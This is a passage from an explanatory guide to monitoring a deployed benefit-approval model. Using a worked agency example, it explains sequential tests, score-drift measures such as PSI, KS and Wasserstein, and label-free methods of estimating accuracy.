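A single test at the conventional 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. For the agency's daily approval rate, the limits are 57.9% and 62.1%. An analyst who runs the test every morning will get a false alarm every 20 days on average, and has a 79% chance ($1 - 0.95^{30}$) of at least one in 30 days.

Pooling the data does not solve the problem. Suppose the provider installs a new version of the model, and each morning an analyst tests whether the approval rate since then differs from 60%. The sample keeps growing, but each test is another opportunity for a false positive. Molitor and colleagues simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero. They ran an ordinary test at the 5% level after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and about 35% of the surveys produced a false positive at some point. A test designed for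 continuous checking kept that share below 5%.

Tests of this second kind can be understood as bets. Imagine staking one euro against the claim that the tool still approves 60% of applications. The bettor suspects that the rate is now 59%. After each approval, the stake is multiplied by $0.59/0.60$, and after each refusal by $0.41/0.40$. If the true rate is 60%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

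$$0.6 \times \frac{0.59}{0.60} + 0.4 \times \frac{0.41}{0.40} = 1.$$

The stake shrinks by about a third on a day with 1,200 approvals and grows by about half on a day with 1,180. If the 60% claim is true, the chance that one euro *ever* grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a 1939 result called Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore check the stake after every application, stop at any moment, and reject the claim if the stake has reached 20 euros. If the rate is 59% from the start of the bet, reaching 20 euros takes a little over a week on average. Statisticians call the running value of the stake an *e-process*.

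The same idea gives a *confidence sequence*. The analyst runs a separate bet against every possible approval rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not yet reached 20. These rates form an interval that changes as data arrive, and the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only for one sample size, chosen in advance. The stronger guarantee requires a wider interval. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about which asylum seekers they would accept. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and confidence sequences excluded it for 20.

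A single bet works best when the agency knows when a change might have happened, as with the new version. When the date is unknown, a bet that has been running for months is nearly worthless by the time the rate falls. After 30 normal days the stake is down to a few millionths of a euro, and it would need about 30 days at 59% just to recover. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new one-euro bet every day and adding up all the stakes. If $L_n$ is the factor by which day $n$'s applications multiply a stake, the total follows

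$$M_n = L_n \times (M_{n-1} + 1).$$

Raising an alarm when $M_n$ reaches 370 guarantees an average run length of at least 370 days if nothing changes. A variant tracks only the largest stake, which makes it a CUSUM in betting form. With the same threshold, the variant would take about 14 days to detect the agency's one-point fall, three more than the ordinary CUSUM, and the version that adds up the stakes is never slower than the variant.

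In return for the delay, the agency gets a guarantee that does not depend on a model of how the data vary. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the field, e-detectors are the first known method with a provable average run length for many problems of this kind. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a related detector for which the chance of a false alarm within $m$ windows is at most $m/A$, where $A$ is the alarm threshold. With $A = 370$, that chance is at most about 8% in the first 30 days. Some versions limit the chance of *any* false alarm, however long the monitor runs, but Shin and colleagues note that these take longer to detect a change the later it comes.

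These methods are still rarely used. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that systems making risk decisions need them because staff check thresholds repeatedly, but its own evaluation uses simple thresholds.

The guarantee also holds only if, in the agency's example, the next application has at least a 60% chance of approval whatever came before it. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a betting-based monitor attached to software that corrects forecasts of electricity use, traffic and weather. The monitor's guarantee requires that the order of the data carry no information. It raised alarms in all 135 runs on real, unaltered data, whereas the nominal 5% level would allow about seven. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in the data. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, because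 it was reading scores from software that kept adjusting itself. When Han and Qu fed it independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most one run out of 60.

In the real data, consecutive observations were dependent partly because they shared 95 of their 96 values. The agency would create the same problem by computing a seven-day average every day and treating the results as independent. Before relying on any of these monitors, it should replay a past period that it believes was normal and count the alarms.

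Han and Qu's monitor also changed the forecasting software automatically whenever it raised an alarm. During one disturbance in the weather data, these changes made the forecast error about 12 times larger than it would have been without the monitor. The textbook chapter warns of the same danger in factories, where unnecessary adjustments make output more variable. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called such adjustments "tampering". The agency should not let an alarm move its cut-off automatically.

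### Real changes with ordinary causes

A statistically sound alarm can have an innocent explanation. Suppose the tool approves 57% of applications at weekends and 61.2% on weekdays because different people apply. The weekly average is 60%, but about 40% of weekend days would fall below the lower three-sigma limit, causing nearly one alarm a week. The agency could compare each day with the same day of the week in the reference period, or use a seven-day window, which holds 14,000 cases and has a standard error of 0.41 points. Three-sigma limits on weekly figures would detect the one-point fall after about 25 days, twice as fast as daily limits but slower than the CUSUM. However, a serious failure on a Monday might not show up until the end of the week, so the agency would need to keep the daily chart too.

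Seasons have a similar effect. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which changes how many patients are ill even when a diagnostic model is working correctly. At the agency, seasonal workers may apply every January, so comparing January with the previous January is more informative than comparing it with December. This requires at least a year of records, and a single year can't show whether a pattern repeats.

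People also change the system on purpose. If the agency raises its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.55, and scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, the tool will refuse another 140 people a day and the approval rate will drop from 60% to 53%. Anyone with a log of changes can quickly explain the resulting alarm. Staff can check the explanation by applying the old cut-off to the stored scores of the new applications. If 60% would have passed, the new cut-off accounts for the entire fall. The agency should then restart its charts around the new rate, or they will keep raising alarms about a deliberate change.

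### Changes in who applies and in how they fare

The approval rate can also fall because different people are applying. Suppose half of the agency's applicants are renewing a benefit and half are applying for the first time. The tool normally approves 70% of renewals and 50% of first-time applications, or 60% overall. Over the following month, the average day looks like this:

| | Reference period | Now | Now, at the old approval rates |
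|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| First-time applications | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 576 of 1,200 (48%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |
| All applications | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,136 of 2,000 (56.8%) | 1,160 of 2,000 (58%) |

The last column shows what would have happened if only the mix of applicants had changed. The rate would have fallen from 60% to 58%, so the *mix part* of the fall is 2 points. The other 1.2 points, from 58% to 56.8%, are the *within-group part*. In symbols, if group $g$ has share $w_g$ and approval rate $r_g$, and 0 and 1 stand for the reference period and now, then

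$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g (w_{g1} - w_{g0})\, r_{g0}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_{g1}\,(r_{g1} - r_{g0})}_{\text{within group}}.$$

The order of the calculation matters slightly. If the agency changes the approval rates first and the mix second, it attributes 1 point to the within-group part and 2.2 to the mix. Averaging the results of both orders gives 1.1 and 2.1. Analysts should choose a method in advance so that nobody can pick the more flattering result afterwards.

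The two parts can have opposite signs. If the tool had approved one percentage point more of each group while the mix changed as in the table, the overall rate would still have fallen to 59%. A one-point drop in the overall rate may also come entirely from a ten-point drop in group B's rate.

A fault can cause the mix part of the change, for example if a broken web page stops people from submitting renewals. The within-group part can arise without a fault, as when first-time applicants fare worse because more of them now have incomes near the limit. That is also a change of mix, but the two-group table cannot show it. If nobody has altered the tool or its data, a within-group fall must come from a change in the applications that the chosen groups do not capture. Splitting the groups further may reveal that change, although each group then has fewer cases and a larger standard error.

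### Choosing the reference period

The agency has to estimate its normal approval rate from past data. A 30-day reference period contains 60,000 applications, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points. Even an error this small matters because a CUSUM adds it up every day. If the estimate is 60.2% and the true rate is 60%, the average run length without a change drops from 335 days to about 160. A full year of data would reduce the standard error to 0.06 points. The agency could instead widen the limits. In the textbook chapter's example, which estimates the normal level and spread from 100 observations, raising the EWMA multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384 gives a 90% chance that the average run length without a change is at least as long as intended.

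Many organisations use a moving reference period, such as the previous 30 days. It adapts to the seasons and needs no maintenance, but it can hide slow drift. Suppose the approval rate falls by 0.02 points a day. The average day in the previous 30 is 15.5 days old, so today's true rate is 0.31 points below the reference, less than a third of a standard error. The gap never grows, because the reference falls at the same speed. Three-sigma limits would raise an alarm about every 266 days, not much more often than if there were no drift. After a year, the approval rate would be 52.7%, and the tool would approve 146 fewer people a day. A CUSUM with the reference fixed at 60% would probably raise an alarm within two months.

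Han and Qu saw a moving reference adapt to a fault much faster. Their monitor compared each forecast error with the previous 250. Errors had already been high for a while when the worst one in the weather data arrived, so it looked only moderately unusual.

A fixed reference becomes outdated when the law or the population changes. The agency can use a moving reference to catch sudden breaks and a fixed one to catch slow drift. It should replace the fixed reference only by a recorded decision, after staff have reviewed a sample of files from the new period. Otherwise an unexplained decline could become the new baseline.

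## How are shifts in confidence scores detected?

The agency's tool approves an application that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99, and the approval rate counts both the same way. Scores can therefore move a long way while the approval rate stays still. Suppose the agency finds this one day:

| Score | Reference period | Now | Applications a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 0.25 | 15% | 25% | 300, now 500 |
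| 0.25 to under 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 500, now 300 |
| 0.5 to under 0.75 | 35% | 25% | 700, now 500 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25% | 35% | 500, now 700 |

The scores have moved away from the middle, but the tool still approves 60% of applications. If scores are spread evenly within each band, their average also stays at 0.55, so a chart of either figure would not show the shift. If caseworkers double-check every application that scores between 0.25 and 0.75, they now see 800 a day instead of 1,200, and nobody checks the other 400. The scores alone don't show whether the tool has become less accurate, but a change this large needs an explanation.

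### Four measures of distance

The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the share of cases in each score band. If band $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of cases in the reference period and $q_i$ in the current window, then

$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

No term is negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. In the example, the two lower bands contribute 0.051 each and the two upper bands 0.034 each, for a total of 0.17. The separate terms help locate a change, and Ba (2026) recommends this kind of breakdown in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*.

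The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right].$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence here is 0.021. For small changes it is about an eighth of the PSI. It cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whereas the PSI has no upper limit.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* (KS) statistic needs no bands. Let $F(s)$ be the share of cases that score $s$ or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the current and reference versions of this curve:

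$$D = \max_s |F_1(s) - F_0(s)|.$$

In the reference period, 15% of applications scored below 0.25, 40% below 0.5 and 75% below 0.75. The shares are now 25%, 40% and 65%, so the largest gap is 0.10. The KS test checks whether chance could plausibly produce a gap that large.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the whole area between the two curves:

$$W = \int_0^1 |F_1(s) - F_0(s)|\,ds.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, a tenth of applications have moved down one band and a tenth have moved up one. Adjacent bands are 0.25 apart, so $W = 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$.

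The same event affects these measures differently. The table compares the example with three other changes, again with scores spread evenly within the reference bands.

| Change | Approval rate | PSI | JS | KS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores move to both extremes, as above | 60% | 0.169 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 5% of applications move from the lowest band to the next | 60% | 0.029 | 0.0037 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
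| 5% of applications move from the lowest band to the highest | 65% | 0.029 | 0.0037 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Every score falls by 0.02 | 57.2% | 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The PSI ignores the order of the score bands, so it is the same whether 100 people move from the lowest band to the next, which changes nobody's decision, or to the highest, which gets them all approved. *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* (Tom, 2022) sets out to correct this fault. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores the order, and the KS statistic measures only the height of the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein distance is three times as large for the move to the highest band because the scores move three times as far.

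The Wasserstein distance can still miss a change that matters. If 5% of applications moved from 0.49 to 0.51, the approval rate would rise by five percentage points, but the distance would be only 0.001, while the KS statistic would be 0.05. For changes among very high or very low scores, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the ends of the distribution than the KS test does.

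The choice of bands also affects the PSI. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) describes ten bands that each held 10% of borrowers and now hold 5% and 15% alternately, which gives a PSI of 0.275. If an analyst merges each pair of neighbours, the five new bands each hold 20% of borrowers both before and after the shift, so the PSI is zero.

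### The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25

Many organisations read a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a reason to act. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E.M. Lewis. Banks wanted to know whether current applicants still resembled the people whose data they had used to build a scoring model. In Lewis's example, a PSI above 0.25 could mean the bank had to rebuild the model. But the book did not connect the cut-offs to sample size or to a stated size of change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, likewise objects that people use them without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real shifts.

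Chance alone makes the PSI larger than zero, by an amount that statisticians can calculate. Suppose nothing has changed, the reference sample is very large, and the window holds $n$ cases in $B$ bands. Then $n \times PSI$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, whose average is $B-1$, so

$$E[PSI] \approx \frac{B-1}{n}.$$

With ten bands and 40 cases, the PSI averages $9/40$, or about 0.22, when nothing has changed, so a small office that applied the usual cut-offs would find a "moderate change" on most days. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples at each of several sample sizes. With ten equal bands and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 cases and in less than 1% of samples of 100 cases.

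If the reference is itself a sample of $m$ cases, its own chance variation raises the PSI's chance average to $(B-1)(1/n + 1/m)$. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) derive the matching formula for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose chance average is an eighth as large. With ten bands and 500 cases in each sample, the PSI averages 0.036 by chance, twice as much as with a very large reference sample. Ba calculates that, with five bands and equal samples, ignoring the reference sample's variation would raise a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to 31.5%. The agency would make this mistake if it compared yesterday with the day before and used limits meant for a long reference period.

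Small windows also produce empty bands. With 40 cases and ten equal bands, at least one band is empty about one day in seven. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so software needs a rule for empty bands, and different rules give very different answers. Potgieter and colleagues leave the empty band out of the sum. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting unusual ship movements, replaces zero with one in a million. If a band that normally holds 10% of cases is empty, this replacement adds 1.15 to the PSI, more than four times the upper cut-off. The same band would add only 0.035 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which needs no rule for empty bands. Ba recommends that measure when some bands are small.

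Empty or nearly empty bands may also partly explain why the PSI raised false alarms on 12 of 30 days in Singh's simulation with 150 cases a day. The chi-square formula predicts about one false alarm in 160 days, even if an alarm on any of the data's 14 columns counts. The KS test, which uses no bands, averaged at most 0.4 days with false alarms at any window size. The simulation tested input columns such as age, not model scores, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

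### When the cut-offs are too high

At the agency, with four bands and 2,000 applications a day, the PSI averages 0.0015 when nothing has changed. A limit of 0.007 would give one false alarm in about 370 days, the same rate as three-sigma limits on the approval rate. The customary limit of 0.1 is 14 times as high. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated the PSI with no change a million times for each sample size from 1,000 to a million cases, and it never reached 0.1.

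The PSI avoids false alarms here, but it can also miss large changes. If the agency computes it from just two bands, refused and approved, the approval rate would have to fall from 60% to about 44%, or about 315 fewer approvals a day, before the PSI reached 0.1. Any smaller fall would count as "little change".

In very large windows, limits based purely on chance flag trivial changes in scores, just as they do for the approval rate. With 200,000 applications a day, a test at the 5% level would flag any PSI above 0.00004. Moving one application in 500 between the two refused bands would usually exceed that limit, although it changes no decisions. Potgieter and colleagues found the same problem in data from a South African financial company. The KS test signalled a serious change in all six of their samples of 10,000 borrowers, including one in which no band's share was more than 0.55 percentage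 points from its reference value.

Potgieter and colleagues try to avoid this by setting a tolerance for the share of cases in each band, with one limit for closer monitoring and a higher one for rebuilding the model. However, the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands it is 0.15 percentage points, and by their test, the model needed rebuilding in four of the six samples. The agency would do better to base its tolerance on consequences, such as how many extra files caseworkers can review.

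Another approach combines the size of the change with a significance test. Harbormaster reports drift if the PSI is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and the KS test is significant at the 5% level. This rule would catch the shift of the agency's scores toward both extremes. It would miss the fall of 0.02 in every score, which leads to 56 fewer approvals a day, because the PSI is only 0.005. The agency could keep the rule's structure and replace 0.1 with a much lower threshold.

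A limit of about 0.041 on the KS statistic gives the agency one false alarm in 370 days. The Wasserstein distance has no equally simple limit, because its chance variation depends on the shape of the score distribution. The agency can estimate a limit by repeatedly drawing 2,000 random cases from its reference period and recording how large the distance gets.

Sample size often matters more than the choice between similar measures. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. With 200 cases in each sample, the PSI detected it 32% of the time and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 27%. With 1,000 cases in each, both detected it about 96% of the time. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and an expected count of at least five in every band.

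### Using a classifier to detect changes in its inputs

Comparing inputs directly is difficult when an application has dozens of fields or a photograph has thousands of pixels, but a trained model has already condensed them into one or a few scores. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, used these scores to detect changes without looking inside the model. In their hypothetical example, an unchanged model finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays in summer and 5% in January, which means the X-rays must have changed.

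Their method also estimates how common each correct answer has become. Suppose reviewed files show that the agency's tool approves 80% of entitled applicants and 36% of the others. If $e$ is the entitled share, the approval rate is $0.80e + 0.36(1-e)$. An approval rate of 60% implies that about 55% of applicants are entitled. If the rate rises to 64.4%, the estimate rises to about 65%. The approval rate rises by only 4.4 points when the entitled share rises by ten, because the tool rejects some entitled applicants and approves some who aren't entitled.

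Unlike detection, the estimate depends on *label shift*, the assumption that the mix of correct answers has changed but cases with the same answer look the same as before. This suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, but it suits benefits less well, because an applicant's circumstances determine entitlement. A data fault breaks the assumption completely. For example, if the tool reads monthly incomes as annual ones and approves 90% of applicants, the formula implies that 123% of them are entitled. That impossible result exposes the problem, but a smaller fault would give a believable wrong answer.

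Lipton and colleagues tested detection by removing some images of the digit 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and applying the KS test to a small neural network's outputs. With no shift, the test gave false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half of the fives, it detected the shift more often than a leading method that compared the images directly. The test also improved as they trained the network for longer.

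Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran a broader comparison on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed examples of one class, and made tiny changes designed to fool the model. They varied the strength of each change and the number of images affected, and repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data. One detector ran a separate KS test on each of the model's ten class scores, with a Bonferroni correction. Another used a chi-square test on only the model's predicted classes.

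| Test images | Shifts detected from scores | From final choices | From raw pixels, with KS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% | 72% |

Tests on the scores detected about as many shifts with 100 images as tests on the final choices did with 1,000. The two detectors used different statistical tests, so the comparison is imperfect. With 100 images, tests on the scores detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Removing examples of one class, which resembles a group of applicants disappearing, went undetected in 30% of experiments even with 10,000 images. All the shifts in the table were artificial, and the agency has one score per case instead of ten.

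Later work treats output-based detection as an established technique. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a method for chest X-rays that tracks predicted probabilities for 14 diseases and can detect shifts such as those caused by COVID-19. The method compares all 14 scores jointly using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. This measure can miss drift, and with default settings it detected almost none of the drift in Singh's simulations.

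*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses KS tests on scores as a baseline for newer methods of monitoring models for tabular data. It uses batches without a shift to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of them would raise a false alarm, instead of relying on the test's theoretical error rate. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several monitoring libraries on satellite and aerial images, partly because the same test may perform differently between libraries. An organisation that changes its monitoring software should therefore recheck its false-alarm rate.

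### What the shape of a change suggests

**A pile-up of scores at one value** usually points to a default value. If one of the agency's ten servers fails and the software gives that server's 200 applicants a default score of 0.5, the PSI is 0.018, well below the customary cut-off. The average score falls by 0.005, less than one standard error. But the agency can easily spot the 200 identical scores by counting how often each exact score occurs. A default in one input field, such as an average income substituted for a missing one, produces a broader hump because the rest of each application still varies.

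**A uniform slide** suggests that something has affected nearly everyone, such as annual pay rises that lift most incomes while the tool's treatment of income stays the same. The average score is the best simple monitor for this. If every score falls by 0.02, the day's average shifts by 3.4 standard errors and the approval rate by 2.6, while the KS statistic stays below its limit on a typical day.

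**Movement to both extremes** can come from a change in how the software converts the model's calculations into scores. Many models compute a total $z$, which can be any number, and then convert it to a score with $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If an update multiplies every $z$ by 1.6, scores above 0.5 rise and scores below 0.5 fall, but none crosses 0.5. The agency's bands would then hold about 23%, 17%, 23% and 37% of applications, close to the example, and the approvals would be the same. Scores could move in a similar way if the form adds a question that helps separate clear cases from doubtful ones, or if scores rise in one group of applicants and fall in another.

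Combining groups or sites can hide such movements. *REDNET-ML* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of harmful algal blooms along the coast of Oman, and compares its 2025 scores with those from 2017 to 2024. Typically, scores in the middle of the distribution fell while very high scores became more common. The PSI ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants but was about 0.79 for all plants combined. The developers concluded that their threshold for action might need periodic adjustment. The agency should compute distances for each office as well as overall.

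**A jump at a model update** is the easiest pattern to investigate, provided the agency records when updates happen. The timing alone does not prove that the model caused the jump, because new data software may be installed the same day, and Naveed and colleagues warn that changes to models, data pipelines and infrastructure can interact in unexpected ways. The agency can ask the provider to score the same 2,000 stored applications with the old and new versions. Because the applications are the same, any difference comes from the model. If the provider has already deleted the old version, the agency can rerun the stored applications through the new one and compare the results with the recorded scores.

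## Can falling accuracy be detected before the right answers are known?

The tool's *accuracy* is the share of applications on which its decision matches the correct answer. Measuring it requires those correct answers, called labels, which often come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from banking. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and it learns of a loan default months after lending the money. Suppose a full review of a file at the benefits agency takes a month.

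Some labels never arrive. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it has repayment labels only for the people it accepted. These are called *selective labels*. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when a hospital responds to a warning and prevents the illness.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

If the agency's scores are calibrated and the average score in each band is the band's midpoint, the tool decides 1,450 of each day's 2,000 applications correctly, or 72.5%. It correctly approves 875 people and correctly refuses 575.

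Now Parliament raises the income limit. The new law makes benefits available to 200 people the tool had correctly refused and 40 it had wrongly approved. The tool is now right about 1,290 applications, or 64.5%. The applications and scores haven't changed, so a monitor of inputs and outputs will miss the drop in accuracy.

Selective labels would make the fall in accuracy even harder to detect. If the agency reviewed only the people it pays, it would see the share of its approvals that are correct rise from 73% to 76%, because some payments that used to be mistakes are now lawful.

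Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. Even someone who knows everything about the old labeled data and the new inputs can work out a model's accuracy on the new data only under assumptions that fix $P(Y \mid X)$ there. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

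The same figures can also give different answers under different assumptions. For example, the approval rate might rise to 64.4%. If entitled applicants look the same as before but there are more of them (label shift), about 65% of applicants are now entitled and accuracy is about 74%. If instead the link between application and entitlement is unchanged, and the approved and refused groups each resemble those from before, about 57% are entitled and accuracy is still about 73%. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes a way to detect changes without labels by assuming label shift, but relying on that assumption would be risky at the agency.

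### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate takes the scores at their word. If they are calibrated, an approval at 0.875 has an 87.5% chance of being right, and so does a refusal at 0.125. Decisions in the two middle bands have a 62.5% chance. In the reference period, 40% of applications fall in the outer bands and 60% in the middle ones, so the estimated accuracy is

$$0.40 \times 0.875 + 0.60 \times 0.625 = 72.5\%.$$

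When the scores move to both extremes and the bands hold 25%, 15%, 25% and 35%, the estimate becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.875 + 0.40 \times 0.625 = 77.5\%.$$

The rise is real only if the scores are still calibrated. They might be, if a new question on the form caused the shift. But if a software update stretched the scores without changing any decision, accuracy is still 72.5%.

Garg and colleagues propose a variant called average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled data to find a confidence level such that the share of cases above it equals the model's known accuracy. The share of new cases above that level is the estimate of current accuracy. At the agency, confidence is the score for an approval and one minus the score for a refusal, and the level is about 0.61. After the shift, about 82% of applications are above it, so the estimated accuracy is about 82%. If the software update caused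 the shift, this estimate is further from the truth than the simple one.

In tests on image and text benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found the method's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works only if the old confidence level also suits the new data, and they acknowledge that it is bound to fail on some shifts.

### Disagreement among plausible models

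Another approach is to look for cases where the training data does not determine the score. Many scoring rules could fit the agency's past files about equally well. They would mostly agree on applicants like those in the files but might disagree on unfamiliar ones, such as people with irregular income from delivery apps. Where they disagree, there is less reason to trust whichever rule the agency happens to use.

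Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a monitor called D3M. It works in three steps:

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output. Sampling from it imitates a collection of plausible models, and the average prediction serves as the working model.
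2. They draw a small batch of ordinary cases that the network did not train on, sample 5,000 sets of predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the working model. They repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
3. In use, the monitor computes the same maximum for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal values, which should give false alarms on about 10% of ordinary batches.

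The third step needs neither labels nor the original training data. Detectron, an older alternative, needs the training data because it trains new models to match the deployed model's outputs on old cases and differ from them on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared both methods, along with a test that checks only for changes in the model's outputs, on data where accuracy was known to fall.

| New data | Output test, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 100 cases |
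|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% | 93% |
| Newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object | 12% | 83% | 74% | 91% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 87% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The new photographs look much like the old ones, so the output test rarely detected a change, while both disagreement methods usually did.

D3M would probably perform worse in deployment than in these tests. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how often those settings detected the harmful shift, and counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on ordinary data. An agency setting up a monitor has no examples of the failure to use when choosing settings. Results also varied a great deal. For 50 heart patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

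The researchers also tested D3M on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 hospital patients. The model's performance hardly changed over the years after its training period, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell and D3M detected it. A good monitor should raise few alarms when performance is stable and detect when it falls, but the age shift was extreme, since about 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group.

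D3M's mathematical guarantees assume that the correct answer for any given case stays the same, so they don't cover the new income limit. Every plausible model learned the old law, so they would all agree on the wrong answer. The method can also fail when the working model is poor, because the alternatives may then disagree as much on ordinary cases as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that, in that situation, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is little higher than the false-alarm rate, and more data does not help.

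Disagreement can also be harmless. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is still right about every new case, even though the new cases fall in a region the old data didn't cover. Some other model that fits the old data will disagree with it there, so Detectron will raise a false alarm, and D3M could too.

### Predicting where the model errs

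Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model can be useful even if it predicts errors quite poorly, because it only has to rank the likely errors above the other predictions.

Suppose the agency trains a monitor on reviewed files and sets a cut-off for flagging applications as likely errors. In the reference period, the monitor flags 10% of all applications: 8% that the tool got wrong and 2% that it got right. A few months later, the monitor flags 16%. If the flagged-but-right share is still at most 2%, then at least 14% of all applications are now both flagged and wrong, up from 8%. The monitor tracks this lower bound with a confidence sequence, which allows continuous checking, and raises an alarm when the increase exceeds what chance and a chosen tolerance would explain.

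The method's weak point is its assumption that the flagged-but-right share won't rise above 2%. If many self-employed people with simple finances start to apply, the second model may flag them because it has learned to flag self-employed applicants, even though the tool handles these cases well. The share could then rise to 8%, and the monitor would report harm where there is none. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held only about half the time, though most violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

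In one set of experiments on four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, researchers left part of the data out of training and gradually brought it back. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and later years. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler monitor detected 1% of the harmful shifts. An agency could take an alarm from a monitor like theirs seriously, but the absence of an alarm would be very weak evidence that accuracy had held up.

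Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron on the health data. With 3,000 new cases, Detectron found 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own monitor found 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised alarms in 1,493 of 1,700 trials that ended before any shift had begun. Nguyen and colleagues reported much better results for Detectron, but they measured how often it caught harmful shifts in data where every shift was harmful, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

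### Reproducing a fault on old cases

Leest and colleagues start from the cause of a change in the data. They describe a music-streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. The data show a drop in listening. The model receives much the same inputs whether people really are listening less or the software has failed to match some users with their listening records and filled in zeros. More subscribers will leave in the first case, but in the second, the affected users' habits and risk of leaving have not changed.

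One standard method gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. When behaviour had changed, it estimated the model's F1 score (a measure between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false positives) to within 0.01. When the records had failed to match, its error was 0.16. A second method assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the answers stayed the same. Its error was 0.41 when behaviour had changed and 0.05 when the records had failed to match. Each method works if the analyst has guessed the cause correctly.

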